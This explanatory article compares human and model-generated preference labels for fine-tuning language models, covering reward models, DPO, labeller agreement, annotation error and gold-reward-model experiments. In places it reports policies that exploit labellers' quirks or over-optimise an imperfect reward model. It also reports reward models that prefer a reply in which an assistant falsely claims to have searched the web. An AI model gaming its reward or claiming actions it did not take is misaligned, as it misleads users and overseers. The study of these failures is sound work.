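# Quality of model-generated preference labels compared with human labels in fine-tuning

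## What is a preference label, and who or what produces it?

To build a language-model assistant, developers first train a network on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. A further stage of fine-tuning uses preference labels. A preference label is a judgment of which of two responses to a prompt is better. Training on many such labels makes the model more likely to produce responses like those judged better.

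People once produced most preference labels, but language models now produce many of them. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that labelling with a language model costs less than a tenth as much as human annotation. It is harder to determine whether using model labels lowers quality, because most pairs of responses have no established correct choice and two careful people can disagree about the same pair.

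### From one comparison to a new model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) includes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, so the user should check a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer, so it is the chosen response and Flan-T5-XXL's is the rejected response. A prompt with its chosen and rejected responses is called a preference pair.

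The label holds very little information. It does not show whether the person cared about the name, the caution or the length of the answer, or whether the chosen response is correct. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook, that a label can be useful even when every response to a prompt is wrong, because it still shows which one is better. Some annotators also mark how strongly they prefer one response, for instance on an eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this rating to a simple choice before training.

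To train on such pairs, developers need a model of how labels arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score for quality and that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

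Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner), $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser), and $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If the two responses score 2 and 1, the probability that the higher-scoring one is preferred is $e^2/(e^2+e^1) = 7.39/10.11$, or 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

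Nobody observes the scores, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. They take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that returns a single number. Then they adjust its weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log \sigma(\Delta_\phi)\big], \qquad \Delta_\phi = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

Here $\Delta_\phi$ is the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one, $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights, $\mathcal{D}$ for the dataset of preference pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over it. If the reward model scores the chosen response 1 higher than the rejected one, the loss on that pair is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$. Had the labeller picked the other response, the loss would be $-\log 0.27 = 1.31$, and the pull on the scores would be nearly three times as strong and in the opposite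 direction. One consequence is that a wrong label does most damage on a pair that the reward model already orders correctly by a wide margin.

The reward model then guides the fine-tuning of the policy, the language model that developers actually want to improve. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the probability of responses with high scores. The quantity to maximise is

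$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

in which $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from which it started, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from that starting point, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those in its training data. The whole procedure has the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people give the labels, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when models do.

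Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their starting point is that the maximisation above has an exact solution: the best policy takes each response's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Solving that equation for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

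where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant. It would be very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, and both responses in a pair share a prompt. In the Bradley–Terry difference it therefore cancels, and only the first term counts. Write $s_\theta$ for that term under the policy in training:

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO) is then the reward-model loss with $s_\theta$ in place of $r_\phi$:

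$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The fraction in $s_\theta$ is a response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability at the start of training. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 4 and lowered that of the rejected response by 6, the term inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (4 + 6) = 1$, which gives the same 73% and the same loss of 0.31 as before. The quantity $s_\theta$ therefore acts as a score, usually called the implicit reward.

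Neither loss has a term for who produced the label. The label only determines which response is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$, so a developer can replace a human labeller with a model without changing the rest of the pipeline. A model can also return a probability for each response, such as 60% for one and 40% for the other, and the reward model can train on that soft label directly. The best-fitting score gap for a 60/40 label is about 0.4, whereas a hard label always pushes the scores further apart.

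### Four kinds of labeller

The first preference labels used to fine-tune language models came from people. Earlier researchers had learned rewards from human comparisons in simple simulated environments. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They sent prompts with four sampled responses each to contractors at Scale AI, a data-labelling company, who picked the best response. The team asked for a choice because people had found it hard to give consistent absolute scores. About 5,000 of these choices were enough to change the model's writing style, and for summarisation the team used 60,000.

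A prompted judge is a general language model that is instructed to compare the responses but has not been trained on the labels in question. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues introduced the approach in *Constitutional AI* (2022) to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They turned each pair of responses into a multiple-choice question. The judge received the conversation, one of 16 written principles (such as an instruction to choose the less harmful response), the two responses marked A and B, and a few worked examples. The probabilities it assigned to A and B served as a soft label. The researchers trained the original RLAIF reward model on 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labeled this way, together with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

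The details of prompting affect the labels. Lee and colleagues found that the order of the two responses could change the judge's answer, especially with smaller models, so they ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. Bai and colleagues had the judge write out its reasoning before it answered. This pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1, and they got better policies by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Human judgment still enters such a system through the wording of the principles and the choice of examples. These inputs are much smaller and easier to inspect than tens of thousands of labels, but also more arbitrary. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose their principles in an ad hoc way.

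A trained labeller gets its standard from examples instead of instructions. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024), Tao and Li split a set of human-labelled pairs in two. They used DPO to train OPT-125M, a very small model with 125 million parameters, on the first part. They hid the human labels of the second part, computed the small model's implicit reward for both responses in each pair, and marked the response with the higher reward as chosen. They then trained a larger policy on these labels. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) follows the same design, using 34,000 human-labelled pairs, a fifth of the dataset, to train a model that labels the rest.

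The reward model in ordinary RLHF is already very close to a trained labeller, because it learns from human labels and then scores responses that no person has seen. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation runs, a reward model trained on 60,000 human judgments scored two million responses. Bai and colleagues also note that the training signal in RLHF generally comes from a model and only indirectly from people. The difference between human and model labels is therefore partly a matter of where in the pipeline the model takes over and how much human data it has learned from by then.

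Finally, the policy can label its own outputs. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B generate responses and then prompted the same model to evaluate them. They trained the model on the resulting preferences with DPO and repeated the cycle, for three rounds in all. This is a prompted judge whose weights change along with the policy's. The judge may improve from round to round, but its mistakes may also feed into the model that makes the next round's labels. Lee and colleagues tested a version in which the judge was the same checkpoint as the initial policy and stayed frozen. It scored each response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, so that run needed no stored preference pairs.

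Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. In *Lecture 7* of a course based on the textbook, he argues that model-generated training data became workable only with GPT-4-class models, because Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were too unreliable.

### Changing the labels and changing the dataset

A preference dataset consists of prompts, responses and labels, each of which can be good or bad. A policy learns little from dull prompts, even if the labels are perfect. The difficulty of labelling depends on the responses. Even an excellent labeller is close to guessing when the two responses are nearly identical, while almost any labeller will get the pair right if one is gibberish. Lambert reports that preference data work best when the responses come from the model in training or a close relative, since models differ in how they write.

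Some experiments hold the prompts and responses fixed and change only the labels. Lee and colleagues trained two reward models on the same pairs, one with the original human labels and one with labels from a prompted judge. Tao and Li compared a policy trained on weak labels with one trained on the original human labels for the same pairs. This design isolates the effect of the labeller, but it also limits how much the two results can differ. If a judge agrees with the human labels on 75 of 100 pairs, then with hard labels the two datasets are identical on those 75 and reversed on the other 25. This overlap makes it less surprising when the two datasets produce similar results.

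Other experiments replace the whole dataset. *Constitutional AI* is an example, although readers often cite it as a test of AI labels. Bai and colleagues compared their model with one trained by RLHF on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and crowdworkers judged theirs more harmless. But the two models differed in several ways:

- The constitutional model began reinforcement learning from a version already fine-tuned on its own revised, less harmful answers, while the RLHF model began from a plain pretrained one.
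- The response pairs for harmlessness came from that revised version, and a model had written 140,335 of the 182,831 prompts.
- The human harmlessness labels dated from a period when the instructions tended to reward evasive answers, whereas the crowdworkers in the final test had instructions to prefer answers that were not evasive.

The result is good evidence for the recipe as a whole, but it does not show that a prompted judge labels harm better than a person would given the same instructions.

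Many later datasets combine the ingredients in a similar way. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes collections in which a pool of language models both writes and evaluates the responses. In some cases, the way the responses are generated determines the label. Lambert gives the example of a prompt for a poem in which every sentence must start with the letter g. A developer generates one poem with that constraint in the prompt and one without it, then marks the first as chosen without anyone comparing the two.

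Comparing whole datasets is often more useful to a team choosing how to build its next model, but only a comparison on fixed pairs directly tests whether a model can replace a human annotator.

### Three tests of label quality

The easiest test is agreement with people, the share of pairs on which the model and a human labeller choose the same response. Lee and colleagues measured it by converting each soft label to a hard one, so that a 60/40 label counted fully for the favoured response, and then counting matches. A weakness of this measure is that it weighs all errors equally. Suppose a labeller reverses one label in five at random, on pairs where the better response is obvious to everyone. A reward model trained on those labels will converge to a score gap of about 1.4, which corresponds to an 80% preference, and will still rank the responses correctly. If the same number of errors all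 favour the longer response, agreement is still 80%, but the reward model learns to score longer responses higher, and the policy will learn to write them.

A second test therefore measures the accuracy of a reward model trained on the labels in question. Researchers count how often the model gives the higher score to the chosen response in held-out pairs. The result depends on who labelled those pairs. If the same judge labelled both the training pairs and the held-out pairs, high accuracy shows only that the judge's choices are predictable. Bai and colleagues avoided this problem by writing and ranking 438 comparisons themselves, then using them to test both prompted judges and a reward model trained on human labels.

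The most direct test of preference labels is the quality of the policy fine-tuned on them. This is often measured by win rate, the share of comparisons in which evaluators prefer the policy's response to another policy's response to the same prompt. Because human evaluation, like human labelling, is expensive, many studies instead use a prompted judge or a gold reward model, which is a larger reward model that stands in for human judgment. Using human evaluators does not guarantee that the test is independent of the labels. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people who had labelled its training data, since the policy may have learned to exploit those labellers' quirks.

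## How reliable are the human labels used as the standard?

Any comparison between human and model labels needs to include the rate at which humans agree with each other, which varies a lot between datasets. Suppose a prompted judge agrees with a human labeller on 75% of pairs. If a second person would have agreed with the first on 95% of them, the judge is a poor substitute, but if the second person would have agreed on only 73%, the judge matches the first labeller about as well as another human does.

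### How often people agree

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports unusually detailed figures. The OpenAI team trained models to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. Labellers first completed paid training, and the team kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before reading each post, labellers wrote down what the two summaries seemed to mean. They then rated on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better.

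The team calculated agreement from which summary each person chose, ignoring how confident they were. They left out pairs on which either person was indifferent, so guessing would give 50% agreement. Leaving out these pairs probably raises the rates, since people would often disagree on them if they had to choose.

| Who is compared | On which TL;DR pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller and researcher | Two summaries from the same 1.3-billion-parameter model | 77% ± 2 |
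| Two researchers | Two summaries from the same 1.3-billion-parameter model | 73% ± 4 |
| Labeller and researcher | The training data as a whole (estimate) | 73% ± 3 |
| Two labellers | The training data as a whole | 72% |
| Two researchers | Pairs they had discussed with each other | about 95% |

The margins of error are wide enough that the difference between 77% and 73% may be due to chance. The choice of pairs matters more. Agreement between labellers and researchers was about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs, where both summaries were random samples from one fine-tuned policy. It was about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest pairs, which compared a model's summary with one written by a person. A judge with 75% agreement would therefore be worse than a good labeller if tested on the easy pairs, but better than most labellers if tested on the hard ones.

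Agreement was much lower in open conversation. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reported about 63% agreement between Anthropic researchers and the crowdworkers who labelled the data. The crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two possible replies at each turn, mostly following their own idea of what "helpful" means. The researchers decided which workers to keep by reading samples of their writing, and did not filter them by label quality.

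The 63% figure comes from about 320 comparisons in a test set that mixes ordinary requests for help with red-teaming, in which workers try to provoke harmful replies and pick the more harmful one, so it does not measure helpfulness alone. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. However, they had already dropped every comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference, which should have removed many close comparisons. The gap between 63% and the TL;DR figures may exist because the labellers received less training and feedback, because a wider range of things can make a reply good, or both.

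A newer dataset appears to have far higher agreement, but the reported figure is a weighted Cohen's kappa, not a percentage of matching choices. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators, with three to five people on each comparison. Annotators for science questions needed a relevant degree, and those for code needed work experience in software. They rated each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The reported kappa of 0.890 is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, with each disagreement weighted by the square of the distance between the ratings. If two annotators each call a different response slightly better, their preference labels are opposite, but their disagreement counts at most a ninth as much as if each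 had called a different response much better.

The selection of the data raises the figure further. Wang and colleagues first kept the three ratings that agreed most with each other on each pair, then discarded pairs on which those three were more than two points apart. If five annotators chose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three would always make the same choice, so keeping the three most similar answers would give unanimous labels every time. Real annotators do much better than chance, and the six-point scale weakens the effect. Still, 0.890 describes only the labels that remained after filtering, so it cannot be compared with 73% or 63% as a measure of how often two people agree.

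### Carelessness, near-ties and differences of value

Labellers may disagree because one of them was careless and picked a response they would reject on a second look. They may also disagree because the two responses are about equally good, which makes each choice close to random, or because they hold firm but different views about which is better. All three lower agreement, but they have different remedies, and only carelessness is clearly a fault in the label.

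A rough test using the TL;DR figures suggests that pure ties are unlikely to explain most of the disagreement. On a subset of pairs labelled by several people, the majority choice of three labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, against 72% for a single labeller. If people disagreed only because they were choosing at random between equally good summaries, voting would not help, because the majority of three random choices is as random as one. Suppose instead that every pair has a better summary and that everyone, researchers included, misses it equally often and independently. Agreement of 72% then implies that each person is right 83% of the time. A majority of three would be right 92% of the time and would agree with a researcher on 78% of pairs, close to the observed 77%. However, Stiennon and colleagues give no margin of error for the 77%, and pairs on which most people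 lean one way would produce a similar gain.

The 95% agreement after discussion supports the same conclusion, since a colleague can point out a mistake that someone missed. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because people also defer to each other in conversation, and agreement that comes from deference doesn't show which summary was better.

Differences of value are harder to find in these numbers, because a summary of a short post leaves less to dispute than advice does. Readers can still differ over length. A longer summary can cover more of the post, and Stiennon and colleagues describe the trade-off between brevity and coverage as arbitrary. When they controlled for length, the share of comparisons in which people preferred their models' summaries to the human-written ones fell by about five percentage points. Preferring the shorter summary is not a mistake, so averaging more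 labels would measure how common that preference is but would not resolve the disagreement.

### From agreement to accuracy

For pairs that do have a better response, simple arithmetic connects agreement with accuracy. Let one labeller be right with probability $a$ and another with probability $m$. On a choice between two responses they agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent,

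$$P(\text{agree}) = am + (1-a)(1-m)$$

Two people who are each right 85% of the time agree on $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745$, or 74.5% of pairs. This is close to the rates on TL;DR, so labellers whose agreement is in the seventies can each be good. If a model agrees with one of these people on 78% of pairs, its accuracy $m$ satisfies $0.85m + 0.15(1-m) = 0.78$, which gives $m = 0.90$. The model is therefore right more often than the person, even though they disagree on 22% of pairs. Even a perfect model would reach only 85% agreement, because the person's labels are wrong on the other 15%.

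This conclusion assumes that people and models make mistakes independently, but they may well make the same ones. Both might favour a confident tone or miss the same factual error. Suppose the person is still right 85% of the time and agreement is still 78%, but both are right on 71.5% of pairs and both are wrong on 6.5%. The person is wrong on 15% of pairs, so the model alone is right on $15 - 6.5 = 8.5\%$. The model's accuracy is therefore $71.5 + 8.5 = 80\%$, which is worse than the person's.

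In general, if both are wrong on a share $w$ of pairs, the model's accuracy is $0.93 - 2w$. Every additional point of shared error lowers it by two points:

| Both wrong | Both right | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78% | 93% |
| 1.5% (independent errors) | 76.5% | 90% |
| 6.5% | 71.5% | 80% |
| 15% | 63% | 63% |

The same 78% could therefore come from a model that is much better than the human labeller or one that is much worse. To tell which, researchers need another source of truth on at least some pairs, such as careful expert review or questions with checkable answers, because more labels from the same kind of labeller do not help.

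The 85% figure for human accuracy has the same weakness. It follows from an agreement rate of 74.5% only if the two people err independently. If a shared habit makes both of them wrong on 10% of pairs, the same agreement rate means each is right only 77% of the time.

### Random and systematic error

The earlier example of random label reversals concerned pairs with an obvious winner. The correct ranking also survives on pairs that divide people. Let $p$ be the probability that careful people prefer response A to response B, and suppose that each label then flips at random with probability $e$. A label in favour of A now arises either from a preference for A that did not flip or from a preference for B that did:

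$$p' = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = (1-2e)p + e$$

If annotators prefer response A with probability $p = 0.7$ and each label is flipped at random with probability $e = 0.2$, A receives 62% of the labels on average. The flips multiply A's lead over 50% by $1-2e$, so A stays ahead for any $e$ below one half. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two scores falls from 0.85 to 0.49. Random error mainly increases the number of labels needed, since detecting a 62% preference with the same confidence as a 70% preference takes about three times as many.

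Systematic error can reverse the order of two responses. Suppose labellers judge responses sensibly but add 1 to the score of any response that contains a web link. Without this error, A scores 0.85 higher than B, and labellers choose A 70% of the time. If only B contains a link, B scores 0.15 higher than A, and labellers choose A 46% of the time. Collecting more labels would make the 46% estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

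Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying is not helpful, but the workers often preferred responses with links that did not work, evidently without checking them. The researchers also tested their reward models on comparisons they had written themselves. In one, a user asks how a US presidential election works. In the better reply, the assistant admits that it does not know. In the worse one, it claims to have searched the web and gives a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors. The reward models strongly preferred the worse reply. This may be partly because they had trained only on model-written text and were unfamiliar with human-written replies, but training on unchecked labels would also produce a preference for fluent answers over honest ones.

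Systematic error also shaped how OpenAI collected the TL;DR labels. Stiennon and colleagues report that labellers in an earlier summarisation project favoured summaries that copied sentences from the source, and that the resulting models looked good to the labellers but fairly poor to the researchers. For the later project, the team answered labellers' questions in a chat room, gave them regular feedback and tracked their agreement with the researchers. These measures can correct a habit that only the labellers have, but they cannot reveal one that the researchers share.

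Some labelling habits change the strength of a preference without changing its direction. In HelpSteer3, ratings for general, science and code prompts cluster around −2 and +2, while ratings for prompts in other languages cluster around zero. Different companies supplied the annotators for the two sets. Wang and colleagues suggest that one company may have trained its annotators to judge more firmly, although easier prompts in the multilingual set could also explain the pattern. A model trained on preference strength may therefore partly learn a labelling company's habits.

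### Do the labels record preferences at all?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether labellers have a preference to report. They draw on survey research going back to Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when they faced the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call an answer without an opinion behind it a non-attitude. A constructed preference is a less severe problem, in which the person forms a real judgment on the spot but bases it on whatever the wording brings to mind, so a different wording would produce a different answer.

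Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these in model training data using PRISM, the dataset that contains the question about the South African president. They found 44 cases in which one person had rated the same response from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified the cases by hand and judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 to be constructed preferences, 4 to be confusion or inattention, and 1 to be a real but unsettled view. One person had rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another had rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

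These cases show that such ratings exist, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot give a base rate, because the search picked out only inconsistent ratings. All 25 non-attitudes concerned greetings, other routine exchanges or factual questions, and none concerned the value-laden content that the paper presents as the main worry. This pattern is partly a product of the method, because the researchers classified a case as a non-attitude when they could not think of a plausible preference about the content. Careless labelling would produce the same inconsistency. The researchers reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, so carelessness is less likely to explain all of them, but it could still explain inconsistent ratings of a greeting.

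Their broader estimates of inconsistency are less reliable. They report that 136 of 683 similar pairs of PRISM ratings, or 20%, were at least 15 points apart. In 70 of the 136, the prompt was identical but the responses were not, and it is not inconsistent to score different responses differently. A robustness check at the same similarity threshold gives 24,138 of 43,933 pairs, or 55%, and the researchers do not explain the difference. All of these figures also concern scores. Someone whose score for a greeting ranges from 10 to 100 might still choose it over an irrelevant reply every time, so unstable scores do not imply equally unstable preference labels.

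The researchers' second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings from 100 people of how harmful it would be to answer a prompt. Three pairs of prompts made what the researchers considered the same request in different words, and people's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Two of the pairs illustrate random and systematic error. On two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the average ratings were 48 and 49, so the differences cancelled out. On two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% gave ratings that far apart, but the averages were 80 and 65. This difference in wording shifted ratings in one direction overall, and a larger sample would not remove the effect.

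Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. To measure each person's consistency, they divided the variation in that person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variation across random sets of the same person's ratings. They simulated a small labelling project by repeatedly drawing five people for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether its harm exceeded 50 out of 100. They compared votes from the whole pool with votes from the more consistent half. The less consistent half rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, so removing it makes the standard stricter as well as more consistent.

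There are several reasons to treat the 18.6% with caution:

- The appendix gives counts instead of percentages: 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did. The percentage roughly fits 17 out of 91 prompts, or both counts together out of 150, and the researchers do not state which they used. On the second reading, filtering out the inconsistent half flipped only about 11%.
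- Because 11 prompts also flipped when the consistent half was missing, some of the change comes simply from using a different pool. The researchers report no comparison with a randomly chosen half.
- The ratio does not compare two answers to the same question. A person who carefully separates mild from severe requests within a theme will have more varied ratings there, and so a higher ratio, than one who rates the whole theme as severe.

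The result shows that the choice of annotators can change harm labels, particularly with five votes per prompt, but not that the filtered labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model, but on TL;DR, leaving out labellers with poor agreement did not help, and most attempts to filter the data made the reward model less accurate.

Non-attitudes would also do less harm than the paper suggests if they were truly random. Suppose 40% of labels reflect no preference and are effectively fair coin tosses. Half of those tosses match the choice that a real preference would have produced, so the effect is the same as flipping 20% of labels at random, and a 70% preference again becomes 62%. The problem is more serious when a labeller with no preference follows a rule of thumb, such as choosing the longer response, because the errors are then systematic.

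### Disagreement as information

Most training pipelines reduce several people's judgments to one label. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, point out that a 3–2 vote therefore usually has the same effect on training as a 5–0 vote. To address this, they assume that each pair of responses has a hidden true preference and estimate how reliably each annotator identifies it. Under that assumption, an annotator who consistently disagrees with the majority for good reasons can look careless.

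Another line of research, often called pluralistic alignment, treats disagreement as something a model should learn. People may split evenly between two responses because the responses are equally good and everyone is indifferent. They may also split evenly because half of them choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose B 90% of the time, perhaps because some want information and others want comfort. The overall preference is 50% in both cases, so an ordinary reward model gives the two responses equal scores, which hides the difference between the cases. When everyone is indifferent, the policy can give either response and nobody loses much. When people are divided, either response will disappoint half of the users, and the policy would do better to ask what the user wants or to adapt to what it knows about them.

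Ghafouri and colleagues accept this argument for stable preferences, but object that a developer should first find out whether the preferences are stable. The simplest way is to give the same person the same pair twice, with enough other work in between that they forget their first answer. On the evenly split prompts above, the indifferent people would repeat their choice half the time. Those with firm tastes would repeat it 82% of the time, even though two people drawn at random would still agree only 50% of the time. Repetition separates unstable answers from stable disagreement, but it cannot show why a stable disagreement exists, since two people may hold the same values and read the word "helpful" differently. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of 10,000 labels, at 50 cents each, would add $250 to a budget of $5,000.

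## What does a gold reward model measure?

Human ratings are too expensive for tracking the quality of many policies throughout training. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), who built the human-feedback simulator *AlpacaFarm*, paid crowdworkers $242 to evaluate one model on 805 instructions. At that price, evaluating 50 checkpoints from one training run would cost about $12,000. Many experiments therefore use a gold reward model instead of people.

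### A model in place of the human labeller

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to measure what happens to a policy's quality as training pushes it harder and harder towards a high score from an imperfect reward model. The experiment had five steps:

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which had learned from human preference labels, and made it the gold model.
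2. A policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the response with the higher gold score became the chosen one. This produced 100,000 preference pairs, a tenth of which they kept for testing.
3. They trained proxy reward models on these labels, ranging in size from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised a policy against each proxy. One method was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.
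5. The gold model scored the resulting responses.

The gold model has no influence on step 4, so any gap between the proxy score and the gold score comes from the proxy's failure to reproduce the gold model's preferences. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a small model imitating a large one resembles a large model imitating people. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) adds that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxy because human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture fully.

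The analogy between a gold reward model and human labelers may fail if reward models resemble each other more than they resemble people. The gold model and the proxies in this experiment had the same architecture and all started from GPT-3 models. Gao and colleagues name correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to human labels.

### Why gold scores rise and then fall

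As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted both against $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. They rescaled the gold scores so that the initial policy averages 0 and one unit is one standard deviation. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

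$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it.

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $n = 16$ this gives $2.77 - 0.94 = 1.84$, so $d$ is about 1.35. The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero, at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and its height there is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the curve looks like this:

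| Responses sampled (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Beyond 147 samples, choosing from more responses leads to a worse selection. In reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the policy typically moves much further from its starting point before reaching it. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it successfully predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

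A toy example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) helps explain the shape. A model gives a good response (quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The proxy correctly ranks the good response above the mediocre one, but it ranks the bad response highest because of a spurious feature. With best-of-n sampling against this proxy, average quality is 0.74 for one sample, 0.84 for 4, 0.76 for 16 and 0.47 for 100. With few samples, the proxy mostly chooses between good and mediocre responses, which it does correctly. With 100 samples, at least one bad response appears 87% of the time, and the proxy always picks it when it does.

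Random error alone would not produce the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, at half the rate if the noise were as variable as the gold score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, where patterns the proxy learned no longer hold. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but not at the lengths that an optimised policy reaches.

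Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ under both methods and reached higher gold scores. In the example above, halving $\beta$ with $\alpha$ fixed would double the peak score and the distance at which it occurs. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 on held-out pairs, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes over the same comparisons gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different ones gave 0.655, so using more comparisons helped more than training longer on the same ones. These labels contained no random error, so the threshold for human labels is probably higher.

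### Making the labels versus scoring someone else's

In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the gold model's preferences are correct by definition because the gold model made the labels. Even if those preferences were strange, they would give a valid measure of how well the proxies reproduce them. The gold model provides as many consistent labels as the experimenter can use and a correct score for every response, including those a policy first writes late in training.

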